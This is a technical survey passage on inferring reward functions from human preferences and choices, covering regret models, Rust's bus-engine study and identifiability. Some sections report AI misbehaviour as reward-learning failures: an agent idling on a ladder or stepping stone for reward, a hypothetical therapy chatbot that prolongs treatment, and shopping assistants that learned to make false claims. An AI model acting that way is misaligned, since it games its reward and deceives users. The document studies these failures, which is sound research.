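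The simulated people compared random segments of length 3. To make the task harder, the first experiment left out pairs that ended in the same state. Even so, the algorithm recovered the same reward function from both people. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical (root mean squared) error to 0.1 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. That is a lot for 25 cells, and nearly three times what Christiano and colleagues used for an Atari game. Their neural networks could generalise between similar situations, though, while this algorithm learned a separate number for each cell.

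Learning slowed when the researchers multiplied the first person's values by 2, 4 or 8. This is probably because large differences in V make choices almost certain, and such choices give little information about small differences in reward. Comparing segments that ended in the same state removed V from the choice and sped up learning, especially when the values were large. A developer can use this method with real raters if enough segments end in the same state.

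### Which algorithms recover the goal

Real people may not choose by bootstrapped return, so Marklund and Van Roy also study what happens when an algorithm assumes the wrong choice model. The table shows whether the algorithm is guaranteed to learn a reward function that matches the person's goal if it has unlimited data and, where needed, knows the true transition probabilities.

| How people choose | Algorithm assumes partial return | Algorithm assumes regret | Algorithm assumes bootstrapped return |
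|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret | Only if their beliefs are correct | Only if their beliefs are correct | Only if their beliefs are correct |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

If people choose by partial return, the bootstrapped model still works, because it can set V to zero everywhere. The regret model may fail. Suppose staying in a good state has a reward of −0.01, moving from there to a bad state has a reward of 0, and every action in the bad state has a reward of −1. People who judge single steps by partial return slightly prefer the move. An algorithm that assumes regret infers from this preference that moving is the better decision, and leaves the good state.

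If people choose by regret, all three algorithms succeed when people's beliefs are correct and fail when they are wrong. They succeed with correct beliefs because an agent can use true advantages as rewards without changing which policies are better. With false beliefs, even the bootstrapped algorithm would give a high reward to driving into the left-hand wall in the treasure grid, because people who choose by regret apply their false belief to every step, not only the last state. Whether an algorithm can separate goals from beliefs therefore also depends on how people choose.

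If people choose by bootstrapped return but the algorithm assumes they choose by partial return, the reward it learns depends on which pairs the developer shows them. Suppose action a has a reward of 0 and action b has a reward of 0.5, but a leads to a state that people value at 1 and b to one that they value at −1. The scores are 1 and −0.5, so 82% of people choose the segment with a. If this pair appears often enough, the algorithm learns that a has the higher reward. This can happen even when people value the states accurately.

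The bootstrapped algorithm does at least as well as the others in every row. However, it has to estimate a second function, and the guarantees don't cover how much data that takes.

### Means mistaken for ends

Standard methods assume that people choose by partial return. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) examine what these methods learn if people instead choose by bootstrapped return. They prove that when people compare single moves from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, the learned reward equals V plus a constant. The algorithm then rewards an agent for being in a promising position, even if the agent never goes on to achieve the goal.

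Their example has three states. A waiting state has a reward of 0, a stepping stone has a reward of −1, and the goal has a large reward. The agent can reach the goal only from the stepping stone, and it then returns to the waiting state, which usually takes many steps to leave. It can also stay on the stepping stone indefinitely. If the goal is worth 100 and the chance of leaving the waiting state is 1% per step, going for the goal earns an average of 0.97 per step. Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives the stepping stone 5 instead of −1. Staying there now appears to earn 5 per step, compared with 1.03 for going for the goal. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward averages −1 per step, the lowest possible.

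A similar failure occurred in a 2018 experiment by Borja Ibarz and colleagues with the game Montezuma's Revenge. The player has to climb a ladder to get a key, but an agent trained on a learned reward stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine a chatbot that treats obsessive-compulsive disorder. Patients start by resisting a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. If the learned reward credits each short success, the chatbot can earn more reward by repeating the first exercise forever than by curing the patient, because a cured patient would leave.

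Mistaking value for reward is therefore more dangerous than mistaking advantage for reward, which preserves the best policy if the advantages are accurate.

### Beliefs about the environment and the agent

*What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (Gong and Zhang, 2020) addresses false beliefs by inferring a person's reward function and beliefs about a robot together from ratings. In a user study where the robot's appearance misled people about it, the method recovered their true preferences, whereas earlier approaches could get them completely wrong.

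*Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested whether such beliefs change people's feedback. The 211 participants, mostly students at Arizona State University, judged plans for an elf who had to reach a cookie without falling into holes. Half read that the ground was stable and half that it was slippery near the edges. They never saw the elf move, so they could not correct this belief by watching. The instructions changed how risky participants thought the edges were, which in turn changed how they compared plans, corrected them and intervened to stop them.

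The trial shows that beliefs matter, but it does not support the bootstrapped model over regret. The plans went all the way to the cookie, and the disputed risk was along the route. The bootstrapped model includes beliefs only in the value of a segment's last state, so it would have to be extended to cover doubts about what happens within the segment.

People's expectations also depend on who will be acting, as with the learner driver on the motorway. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues replace the best policy in the regret formula with the policy the rater expects the agent to have after training. They prove that, with noiseless answers about single steps, misjudging the value of one action by δ lowers the trained agent's expected return by at most δ/(1 − γ). With a discount factor γ of 0.9, this limit is ten times the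 error.

In their simulated grid with cliffs, an agent that never moved at random had an average return of 7.9 if the simulated raters expected this and 3.5 if they expected random moves half the time. An agent that moved at random half the time averaged −8.5 if the raters expected no random moves and −7.4 if they expected the true rate. But accurate beliefs were not always best, since with 10% random moves, raters who expected a perfect agent produced better results than raters who expected the true rate.

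Dandekar and colleagues also recruited 259 people to compare videos of a self-driving car, and analysed the responses of 138. People who had first watched the car crash chose cautious driving more often than people who had watched it drive well (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who had watched no introductory video.

### Beliefs that the AI can influence

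A chatbot can change what people expect. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on feedback from a language model that played the customer. One version learned from feedback given right after the conversation, and the other from feedback given after the simulated customer had seen how the purchase turned out. The first version learned to make false claims, for example that a television had 8K resolution.

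In a study with 200 people, satisfaction straight after the conversation was almost the same for both versions, at 3.74 out of 5 for the first and 3.69 for the second. But 64% of people regretted their decision with the first version, compared with 23% with the second. Average utility was −0.16 for the first version and 0.43 for the second, on a scale from −1 for a product that failed the customer's requirement to 1 for the cheapest suitable one.

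Estimating V separately would not solve this problem by itself. If every conversation ends before the customer uses the product, the comparisons reflect only expectations, and the algorithm cannot learn what the customer wants from the product. Showing the outcome adds the missing rewards to the segment. Liang and colleagues argue that even an imperfect simulation helps, as long as the assistant's sales talk cannot influence it.

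People can also be wrong about what has already happened. In an early experiment, raters praised a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* proposes crediting the praise to the grasp that raters believed they saw. Its model includes the features that a rater believes each clip contains and how much the rater values each one. If raters believe, for example, that every grasped ball is also lifted, the developer cannot tell from their praise which of the two they value. This ambiguity disappears if the believed combinations of features are varied enough to cover those possible in the environment. But the developer has to know what raters believe, which is a demanding requirement.

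When part of the state is hidden, such as a user's intentions, the algorithm's own estimate of it may be wrong. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) bounds the resulting error in the learned reward. One part of the bound shrinks as people make more comparisons, but another part, which comes from the algorithm's inaccurate model of the environment, does not.

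## The view that goals should be inferred from people's own actions over time

Raters compare behaviour that someone or something else produced, whereas economists more often study what people do themselves when they have to live with the results. Their main model is dynamic discrete choice, in which a forward-looking person repeatedly picks one of a few actions. *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) applied it to the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who managed maintenance for the city buses in Madison, Wisconsin.

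### Harold Zurcher's buses

Every month, Zurcher decided for each bus whether to keep the engine or install one rebuilt in the company's workshop. An old engine was more likely to fail on the road, but a replacement cost several thousand dollars. Rust obtained records for 162 buses from December 1974 to May 1985, which included 124 replacements. On average, Zurcher replaced an engine after more than five years and 200,000 miles, but the mileage ranged from 82,400 to 387,300.

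Rust describes the problem as an MDP:

- The state is the mileage since the last replacement, in 90 bands of 5,000 miles.
- The actions are to keep the engine or replace it.
- A bus that keeps its engine moves up by zero, one or two bands in a month, with probabilities that Rust estimated from the odometer readings. A replacement resets the mileage to zero.
- The reward is minus the month's costs. Replacing the engine has a fixed cost, and keeping it has an operating cost that rises with mileage.

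The operating cost includes maintenance, fuel and the goodwill lost when a bus breaks down. Nobody had recorded what Zurcher thought that goodwill was worth, so Rust inferred the total operating cost from Zurcher's decisions. Rust used the 104 newest buses, which gave 8,156 monthly decisions, of which only 60 were replacements.

In one version of the model, the operating cost rises linearly, which leaves two cost figures to estimate. As in any logit model, choices determine these figures only in units of the noise. But Rust also knew the dollar cost of a replacement, and dividing it by the estimated replacement cost gives the dollar value of one unit. The last two rows of the table use this conversion.

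| | Newer buses (1979–83) | 1975 buses |
|---|---|---|
| Actual cost of a replacement | $9,499 | $7,513 |
| Estimated cost of a replacement, in noise units | 11.73 | 10.08 |
| Rise in monthly operating cost per 5,000 miles, if Zurcher looks ahead | $3.91 | $1.71 |
| The same, if he considers only the current month | $126 | $70 |

Zurcher replaced the newer buses' engines 57,600 miles earlier on average, even though those engines cost more. In the model, he did this because the newer buses' operating costs rise about twice as fast.

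The third row uses an assumed monthly discount factor of 0.9999, so Zurcher counts nearly all the future savings from a new engine. The fourth uses an assumed factor of 0, so he would replace an engine only if the savings within the month justified it, and those savings would have to be very large. At 200,000 miles, a 1975 bus would cost $68 a month more to run than one with a new engine if Zurcher looks ahead, and about $2,800 a month more if he does not.

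Zurcher's decisions fit the forward-looking model only slightly better. If he had been short-sighted, an improvement in fit this large would occur by chance with a probability of 0.029 for the newer buses and 0.053 for the 1975 buses. Ferrall (2021), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, rebuilt the mileage data, found small discrepancies and raised the second figure to 0.078. A fuller replication under the same title repeats all six of Rust's main tests and finds essentially the same probabilities. Pooling all the buses lowers the probability to about 0.0004, but Rust's tests also reject the assumption that both groups have the same parameters.

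Rust also could not determine the shape of the cost curve from the data. He tried linear, square-root and several other curves, and his specification test rejected none of them. An analyst who is wrong about how far ahead a person looks may therefore infer a very different goal and still fit the data almost as well.

### Payoffs that only the decision-maker sees

If mileage were all that mattered, the best policy would be to replace every engine at the same mileage, but Zurcher did not do this. An analyst could add random errors to the policy, but Rust considers this inconsistent, because the model would assume both that Zurcher makes the best decision and that he randomly departs from it.

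Rust instead gives each action an extra payoff, e(a), that Zurcher sees and the analyst does not. This payoff might be very low for keeping the engine if a component has just failed, or for replacing it if all the service bays are full. Zurcher always takes the best action given what he sees, but his choices look random to someone who sees only the mileage.

The private payoffs are independent Gumbel draws, with new ones every month. They affect the future only through Zurcher's action. Rust admits this is a strong assumption. It implies that if Zurcher hears a knocking noise in March and keeps the engine anyway, the noise has no bearing on April.

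Let Q(s, a) be the action value without the private payoff. Before Zurcher sees this month's draws, the value of a state is the average of the highest Q(s, a) + e(a). The Gumbel distribution gives a simple formula for it. The probability that every action falls below x is the product of the terms exp(−exp(−(x − Q(s, a)))). That product equals exp(−exp(−(x − L))), where L is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q(s, a)) over all actions. The highest payoff therefore also has a Gumbel distribution, shifted by L. If the draws are scaled to average zero, its average is exactly L, so

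V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · (average of V over the possible next states)

Together these make up the smoothed Bellman equation. The ordinary Bellman equation has the highest action value in place of the log of the sum. The probability of an action is

P(a in state s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

This is the logit rule, with action values as the utilities. The earlier estimate of Ana's cost per step in the grid was based on the assumption that she plans as if she will never slip. The smoothed equation does not need this assumption, because the value of each state already accounts for later choices that look random.

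### The nested fixed point method

Suppose Ana owns a van whose engine is either new or old. A new engine costs nothing to run, but it is old by the following month. When the engine is old, she can keep it for another month at a cost of c, or replace it at a cost of 3 and have a new one next month. Her discount factor is 0.9. An analyst sees her keep an old engine 73% of the time and wants to estimate c.

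Rust's method, called nested fixed point, has an outer loop that searches for the best parameters and an inner loop that solves Ana's problem for each guess:

1. Guess a value of c.
2. Solve the smoothed Bellman equation for that guess.
3. Calculate the predicted choice probabilities, and from them the likelihood of the observed choices.
4. Change the guess to raise the likelihood, and repeat.

A guess of c = 2 predicts that Ana keeps an old engine 47% of the time, which is too low. A guess of 1 gives 79%, which is too high, and a guess of 1.2 gives 73%.

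The inner loop accounts for much of the computation. On Rust's IBM PC, solving for 90 mileage bands took about a minute, and a full evaluation of the likelihood took four minutes. With the standard solution method, the number of operations grows with the cube of the number of states, so ten times as many states take about a thousand times as long.

### The conditional choice probability method

Hotz and Miller (1993), in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, avoid the inner loop by reading values from the choice frequencies. Two facts follow from the logit rule:

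Q(keep) − Q(replace) = log[P(keep) / P(replace)]

V(old) = Q(keep) − log P(keep)

If Ana keeps an old engine 73% of the time, the first formula gives a gap of 1 in favour of keeping it. The second implies that being free to choose is worth 0.31 more to her than having to keep it.

The analyst can now compare her two options without solving her problem. If she replaces the engine, she pays 3 now and nothing next month, and has an old engine the month after. If she keeps it, she pays c now. Next month she has an old engine and a free choice, which is worth the same as paying c, gaining 0.31 and having an old engine the month after. Both options lead to the same position after two months, so everything later cancels:

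3 − c − 0.9 · (c − 0.31) = 1

The solution is again c = 1.2. If the analyst ignored the future, the equation would be 3 − c = 1, and the estimate would be 2.

Few problems cancel so neatly. When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the general procedure is:

1. Count how often people take each action in each state, and how often each state follows.
2. For every state and action, calculate the expected discounted total of each feature if people continue to choose with those frequencies. Do the same for the private payoffs, which average −log P(a) when the person chooses action a.
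3. Fit a logit model to the choices, with the feature totals as explanatory variables. The coefficients are the reward weights.

The second step only requires solving a few sets of linear equations once. The feature totals are successor features, which Knox and colleagues used to approximate regret, but here the totals describe the policy that people actually follow. Hotz and Miller applied the method to parents' decisions about contraception, using data from the National Fertility Survey.

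This method requires less computation but is less precise, because choice frequencies are unreliable in states that people seldom visit. In 2002, Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira proposed repeating the procedure, each time replacing the frequencies with the probabilities that the fitted model predicts. Rawat and Rust explain that if the repetitions converge, they give the same estimate as the nested method with less computation.

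### Maximum causal entropy

Machine-learning researchers arrived at almost the same model by another route. Suppose an analyst has records of taxi journeys and knows the average distance, number of turns and time on motorways. Many policies would produce these averages. Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed choosing the most random of them, because any further pattern in the policy would be one that the averages do not support. Formally, their method from 2010 maximises

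E[−Σ γᵗ · log π(aₜ|sₜ)]

subject to the condition that the policy's expected feature totals equal the observed ones. This quantity is the policy's causal entropy. A 2008 version also counted randomness in the environment, which biased the method towards risky behaviour when actions had uncertain results.

The usual way to solve such a problem is to attach a multiplier to each condition. In this case the multipliers turn out to be the weights of a reward function. The resulting policy follows the logit rule, with action values that satisfy the smoothed Bellman equation. To find the weights, an algorithm repeats three steps:

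1. Solve the smoothed Bellman equation for the current weights.
2. Calculate the expected feature totals of the resulting policy.
3. Change each weight in proportion to the observed total minus the expected total.

For example, if the drivers spent more time on motorways than the policy does, the algorithm increases the weight on motorways. The difference between the two totals is also the slope of the log-likelihood, so the algorithm finds the same weights as maximum likelihood in the econometric model. With this approach, Ziebart and colleagues correctly predicted nearly 80% of the held-out paths in a set of Pittsburgh taxi journeys.

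### What the randomness means

The two models agree because a bonus for randomness has the same average as the private payoffs. Ana's private payoff from the option she chooses averages 0.31 when she keeps her old engine and 1.31 when she replaces it. Weighted by how often she does each, the average is 0.58, which is also the entropy of a 73–27 split.

In the econometric model, Ana gains this 0.58 because she replaces the engine in the months when replacing it suits her, whereas in the machine-learning version it is a reward for being unpredictable. Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why people would care about being unpredictable.

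In a third interpretation, the randomness is error. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, applies the logit rule to the ordinary action values. A person in this model plans as if all her later choices will be perfect, but sometimes picks a worse action.

These interpretations can imply different things about what a person wants. Suppose a person can take two actions in a state, worth 0 and −2, and she takes the second 12% of the time. If she has private reasons for doing so, the state is worth log(1 + exp(−2)), or 0.13, to her. With only the first action it would be worth 0, so she would slightly prefer to keep the second available. If she takes the second action by mistake, the state is worth −0.24 on average, and she would prefer to have that action removed.

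How we interpret Zurcher's departures from a fixed mileage affects what a machine should do, as it does with raters who pick the less popular text. Replacing engines by mileage alone would improve on his decisions only if those departures were mistakes rather than responses to drivers' reports and full service bays.

### Training a policy on recorded choices

Economists mostly use inferred rewards to predict how people would respond to a change. Denmark, for example, has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, so past data are of little help in predicting the effects of a lower one. According to Rawat and Rust, Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated drivers' preferences under the existing tax and simulated alternatives. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would make most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions.

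Li, Yang and Wang (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, use dynamic discrete choice to train a machine. Their data are n recorded runs of H steps each, which show one person's states and actions but no rewards. Their algorithm has three stages:

1. Estimate the action values by fitting a logit model to the choices at each step. The value of each state is then the average of its action values, weighted by how often the person would choose each action.
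2. Estimate the rewards. An action value is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so the algorithm subtracts the second part and regresses what is left on features of the state and action. The regression averages out chance in which state came next.
3. Plan with the estimated rewards, but subtract a penalty from each action that depends on how little data there is about it.

In the simplest case, each combination of state and action has its own estimate, and the penalty is proportional to 1/√(N + λ), where N is the number of times the combination occurs in the data and λ is a small constant. With λ = 1, an action the person never took has ten times the penalty of one she took 99 times. Without the penalty, the planner would tend to pick actions whose rewards it had overestimated by chance.

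The algorithm uses the person's discount factor only in the first two stages. The machine then plans for the undiscounted total, so it can pursue a short-sighted person's goal while giving later outcomes more weight than she does. But the algorithm has to be given her discount factor, and in Zurcher's case a wrong one changed the inferred costs by a factor of 30 to 40.

The state values in the first stage also leave out the private payoffs. In the example with two actions, the algorithm would value the state at −0.24 instead of 0.13. Li and colleagues say that including the payoffs would not make their analysis harder. But it would change the rewards the algorithm infers from the same choices.

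Their main result limits how far the trained policy can fall short of the best one. With high probability, the shortfall is at most a constant times

(1 + γ) · |A| · d^(3/2) · H² · e^H · √(log(dHn/δ) / n)

where |A| is the number of actions, d is the number of features and δ is the chance that the limit fails. The data only have to cover what the best policy would do, not every possible situation. Rewards and expected next-state values must be linear in the features, and one action must have a known value of zero in every state.

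Compared with standard results for data that include rewards, the main loss is the factor e^H. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so two actions can differ in value by up to H. The person would then choose the worse one with probability of about e^(−H), or about once in 22,000 times if H is 10. An analyst would seldom see that choice and could not tell how bad the action was. Because the limit shrinks with the square root of n, making up for a factor of e^10 would take about 485 million times as much data. This is a worst case, and Li and colleagues leave open whether a better method or proof could reduce it.

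The result is theoretical, and the main text reports no experiments, so there is no evidence here on whether people choose in this way or how the algorithm performs with a realistic amount of data.

### Larger problems

The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is a 2024 study of Google Maps, in which Barnes and colleagues fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips to capture how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. Roads suit this approach because the transitions are simple, with a left turn always leading to the same street.

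In other settings, nobody can write down the transition probabilities. For instance, readers of a serialised online novel decide whether to pay for the next episode based on what they expect to happen in it. Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026), whose study Rawat and Rust describe, used the text of the chapters as the state. Their adversarial method adjusts the reward function until a second network can no longer tell the model's choices from those of real readers. Their estimates suggest that a publisher would earn more by charging for the most gripping episodes and leaving weaker ones free.

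Several recent methods also work directly from observed sequences of a state, an action and the next state. Karun Adusumilli and Dita Eckardt (2025) keep Hotz and Miller's procedure but replace its second step with temporal-difference learning, which updates the estimate for each state using the estimate for the state that followed it. They then correct for errors in these estimates. Rust's method is more precise if the analyst has a correct and simple model of the transitions, but this advantage disappears as the model becomes more complicated.

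Khwaja and Srivastava (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Computationally Efficient Conditional Choice Simulation Estimation*, speed up a related method that uses a model of the environment to simulate a person's future choices. The older version simulates a long path but updates only the value of its starting point, while theirs updates the value of every state and action along the path. In tests on simulated data with about 5.8 million states, their version was 6 to 14 times faster.

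GLADIUS, by Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), trains one neural network to estimate action values and another to estimate the average value of the next state. It calculates the reward by subtracting the discounted second estimate from the first. The second network is necessary because a single observed next state may be better or worse than average. An algorithm that only minimises the squared difference between an action value and what followed also penalises this chance variation, which distorts the estimates. GLADIUS uses the estimated average to subtract the part due to chance. Rawat and Rust report that it was the first method of its kind with a proof that it converges to the best solution, provided that the networks can represent the true values and one action in each state has a known reward.

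GLADIUS and the temporal-difference method of Adusumilli and Eckardt need no model of the environment, but they assume that people's expectations match what usually happens. A false belief like Ana's in the treasure grid would therefore distort the rewards these methods infer.

### Confidence intervals without a known reward

Classical econometric methods provide standard errors but require a simple reward function. Neural networks allow for complicated rewards but usually give no valid measure of uncertainty. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, combine the advantages of both by using the logarithm of the choice probability as a substitute for the reward. From the formulas above,

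r(s, a) = log P(a in state s) + V(s) − γ · (average of V over the possible next states)

In the sum of discounted rewards along a sequence, each V except the first cancels against the one from the step before. The remaining V is the value of the starting state, which is the same for every policy, so the difference in total reward between two policies is the same under the substitute as under the true reward.

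Ana's van provides a check. With c = 1.2 and a replacement cost of 3, never replacing an old engine has a total reward of −12.0, and always replacing it has one of −15.8. The substitute gives −0.31 for each month she keeps an old engine, −1.31 for each replacement and 0 for a month with a new engine. The totals are −3.1 and −6.9. The gap is 3.8 both times, and the second calculation did not require either cost. (Neither total includes the private payoffs, which are the reason that Ana sometimes replaces the engine.)

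Flexible machine-learning models can estimate the choice probabilities and transitions. Van der Laan and colleagues correct for the errors in those models, which gives confidence intervals that are valid in large samples. The intervals still depend on the logit rule and on knowing the person's discount factor. The substitute may not give the right comparison in an environment with different transitions.

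### Actions compared with judgements

Rust chose to study Zurcher partly because Zurcher had worked in bus maintenance for more than 20 years and presumably valued his job, whereas people in laboratory experiments may have little at stake and too little time to learn. The same criticism applies to a crowdworker who compares two clips. Actions are also cheap to collect in large numbers. The travellers in the Google Maps study, for example, did not have to answer any questions.

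Models based on actions can also predict behaviour under conditions absent from the data used to estimate them. According to Rawat and Rust, Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin estimated a dynamic model on the control group of a field experiment, and it accurately predicted how behaviour changed in the treatment group. A model that only reproduced the control group's behaviour could not have predicted that change.

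But competent people produce little evidence about the situations they avoid. Zurcher chose replacement in fewer than 1% of his decisions, and careful drivers provide almost no data on which of two accidents is worse. An experimenter can show raters both accidents and ask which is worse.

To infer rewards from actions, the analyst must also know people's options, beliefs and discount factor, and systematic planning errors distort the inferred reward. Asking people to compare segments that end in the same state avoids much of this difficulty if they judge by bootstrapped return.

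Experienced people's actions are probably better evidence than comparisons when a machine will do work those people already do, such as planning routes. The case for comparisons is stronger when the machine will reach situations that people avoid or lack the skill to handle. A developer can also fit one reward function to both kinds of data, but should then estimate a separate noise scale for each, because the apparent randomness has different causes, such as full service bays in Zurcher's choices and mistaken clicks in raters' comparisons.

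## Whether unlimited data would reveal the reward function

More data makes an estimate more precise, but it cannot decide between two reward functions that predict exactly the same choices. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of some kind, together with the assumed choice model, leave only one possible value for it. An analyst may want to identify any of the following:

- the reward function itself
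- the best policy in the environment where people gave the data
- the best policy in a changed environment

In Ana's grid, for example, learned advantages lead to the same best policy as the true rewards, but they may not once someone builds a wall across the grid. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) connects this problem to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people change their decision rules when their circumstances change, so a rule estimated under the old circumstances is a poor guide to the new ones.

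### One free number for every state

Records of people's actions show how often they take each action in each state. Under the logit rule, these frequencies determine only the differences between action values in the same state. Ana's grid has 15 cells outside the goal and four moves in each, so there are 60 rewards to find. The four frequencies in each cell add up to 1, so the data contain only 45 independent numbers, 15 fewer than the analyst needs, with one missing for each cell.

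Cao and colleagues prove that these missing numbers can be anything. Choose any value V for each state, and exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed choices:

r(s, a) = log P(a in state s) + V(s) − γ · (average of V over the possible next states)

This result assumes that the analyst knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the scale of the noise. Without noise, the data reveal even less. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that a constant reward makes every policy optimal, so such a reward is consistent with anything a person does.

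### A reward that fits perfectly and predicts badly

The simplest choice is to set every V to zero, so that the reward is the logarithm of the choice probability. Van der Laan and colleagues use this substitute reward to compare policies within one environment. It fits the observed behaviour perfectly, but it can fail if the transitions change.

In the example of Ana's van, a new engine is always old by the following month. An old engine costs 1.2 a month and a replacement costs 3, and Ana replaces an old engine 27% of the time.

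Now suppose a better engine comes on the market, with a 50% chance each month of staying new. Solving the smoothed Bellman equation with the true costs predicts that Ana will replace an old engine 36% of the time. With the substitute, the prediction stays at 27%. It would be 27% for any engine, because the substitute makes every state worth the same, so where an action leads has no effect on the predicted choice.

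A machine that plans with the substitute also makes the wrong decision. Under the true costs, the total reward is now −11.4 for always replacing an old engine and −12.0 for never replacing it. Under the substitute, the totals are −5.0 and −3.1, so the machine never replaces the engine.

### Potential-based shaping

Two reward functions that explain the same choices differ by a pattern known as potential-based shaping. Give each state an arbitrary number h, called its potential, and add this bonus to the reward of each step:

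γ · h(next state) − h(current state)

Over a sequence of steps, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel. If the potential of each cell in Ana's grid is its state value, a step towards the goal has a reward of −1 + 1 = 0 and a step away has a reward of −1 − 1 = −2. These rewards equal the advantages of the steps. From row 3, column 2, every route to the goal gains the same total bonus of 4, so the ranking of the routes is unchanged.

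In 1999, Andrew Ng and colleagues proved that such a bonus leaves the best policies unchanged in every environment. Their theorem doesn't cover the van example, where a shaped reward led to the wrong policy. The bonus in the theorem depends on the state that actually follows, but a reward fitted to recorded choices contains the bonus averaged over the old transitions. With the true state values as potentials, a month in which a new engine stays new would earn a bonus of 0.8. The fitted reward doesn't include this bonus because new engines never stayed new in the data.

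Some algorithms try to learn the potential separately so they can discard it. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment by Justin Fu and colleagues (2018) with a simulated four-legged robot that lost the use of two legs after training. An imitation method whose learned reward depended on the original body failed completely. Fu's method used one neural network for the reward and another for the potential, and the robot learned to crawl using the extracted reward. But the proof that this method separates the two requires deterministic transitions and a reward that depends only on the state. When rewards also depend on actions, as with the cost of a new engine, a change in one network can offset a change in the other.

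### Assuming that one payoff is known

The data leave one number per state undetermined, and economists usually supply it by assuming that they know the reward of one action in every state. If an analyst knows that a replacement costs 3 and a month with a new engine costs nothing, the 27% replacement rate implies that a month with an old engine costs 1.2.

Often the analyst does not know the payoff and sets it to zero. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, note that choice data cannot refute this assumption without further restrictions, but that it may change predictions about new circumstances. If the analyst sets the payoff from replacing an engine to zero, the same 27% implies that Ana enjoys running an old engine, with a payoff of 0.38 a month. The model then predicts that she will replace engines less often if the new ones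 are better, because she would have to wait longer after each replacement to have an old engine again.

Li and colleagues, whose algorithm trains a machine on recorded choices, instead assume that one action's total value, including everything that follows it, is zero in every state. For the van, suppose that action is keeping the engine. Its true total value is −8.0 with a new engine and −9.2 with an old one. If both are set to zero, the inferred running cost is the same for old and new engines, since both will be old next month.

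The table gives four reward functions for the van. All of them predict the observed 27% with the original engine.

| Basis of the reward function | Month with an old engine | Replacement | Month with a new engine | Predicted replacement rate with the better engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True costs | −1.20 | −3.00 | 0 | 36% |
| Logarithm of choice probabilities | −0.31 | −1.31 | 0 | 27% |
| Replacing assumed to have no cost | +0.38 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
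| Keeping assumed to have a total value of zero | −0.28 | −1.00 | −0.28 | 24% |

The zero-value assumption is exactly right if the action ends the task with no reward or penalty. Rawat and Rust explain how Lee, Sudhir and Wang used such an action in their study of serialised novels. A reader can always stop, and the model gives stopping a payoff of zero, with no later payoffs. This fixes the potential, so the reward from reading the next episode can be inferred from how often people read on. The assumption is plausible for novels, but it would fail if readers hate to stop at a cliffhanger. Stopping there would then have a negative payoff, and the model would count their reluctance to stop as enjoyment of the next episode.

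Van der Laan and colleagues generalise the assumption that the analyst knows the reward of one action, requiring only the average reward in each state under some reference policy. This average could come from a separate dataset of recorded rewards. For example, a garage with receipts for a sample of vans could supply the average monthly cost at each engine age.

### What comparisons reveal if people judge by regret

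Comparisons of segments leave different aspects of the reward function undetermined. Knox and colleagues call a choice model identifiable if unlimited answers about every possible pair of segments lead to a reward function that has the same best policies in the original environment as the true one. Under this definition, the learned reward function can still differ from the true one.

The regret model is provably identifiable. The lowest possible regret is 0, and only segments made up entirely of best actions have it. A fitted reward function that reproduces all the answers must rank the segments in the same order, so the same segments have the lowest regret under it. Those segments show which actions are best in each state, and this determines the best policies.

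The proof works for the logit rule and any other rule under which people are more likely to choose the segment with less regret, and equally likely to choose either if there is no difference. This includes rules under which people never make a mistake. But the proof requires answers about every pair of segments, and even Ana's small grid has about a thousand three-step segments, which form about half a million pairs.

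Like recorded actions, regret-based comparisons do not reveal how to act in a changed environment, because shaping leaves regret unchanged. In the grid, the rewards of 0 and −2 imply the same regrets as the true reward of −1, so no number of answers can distinguish them.

### Three failures of partial return

If people judge by partial return, by contrast, one-step comparisons can reveal how rewards differ between states. Under the logit rule, if people prefer one step to another 88% of the time, the preferred step's reward is 2 higher, wherever the two steps take place. Shaping would change these differences, so people's answers rule out shaped versions of the reward function. Knox and colleagues nevertheless prove that, in three situations, the partial-return model can fail to reveal even the best policy in the original environment.

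An agent can choose a safe action with a reward of 0 or a risky action with a 50% chance of a win and a 50% chance of losing 10. If a win is worth 11, the risky action has an average reward of 0.5 and is the better choice. If a win is worth 9, its average reward is −0.5 and the safe action is better. In both cases, people who judge by partial return and make no mistakes prefer the win to the safe result and the safe result to the loss. Because they give the same answers in both cases, even unlimited answers would not reveal which action is better.

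Rankings of outcomes reveal only ordinal utility, but choosing between gambles requires cardinal utility. People who judge by regret rank decisions rather than outcomes. They prefer the risky action when a win is worth 11, even if they see it lose, and the safe action when a win is worth 9.

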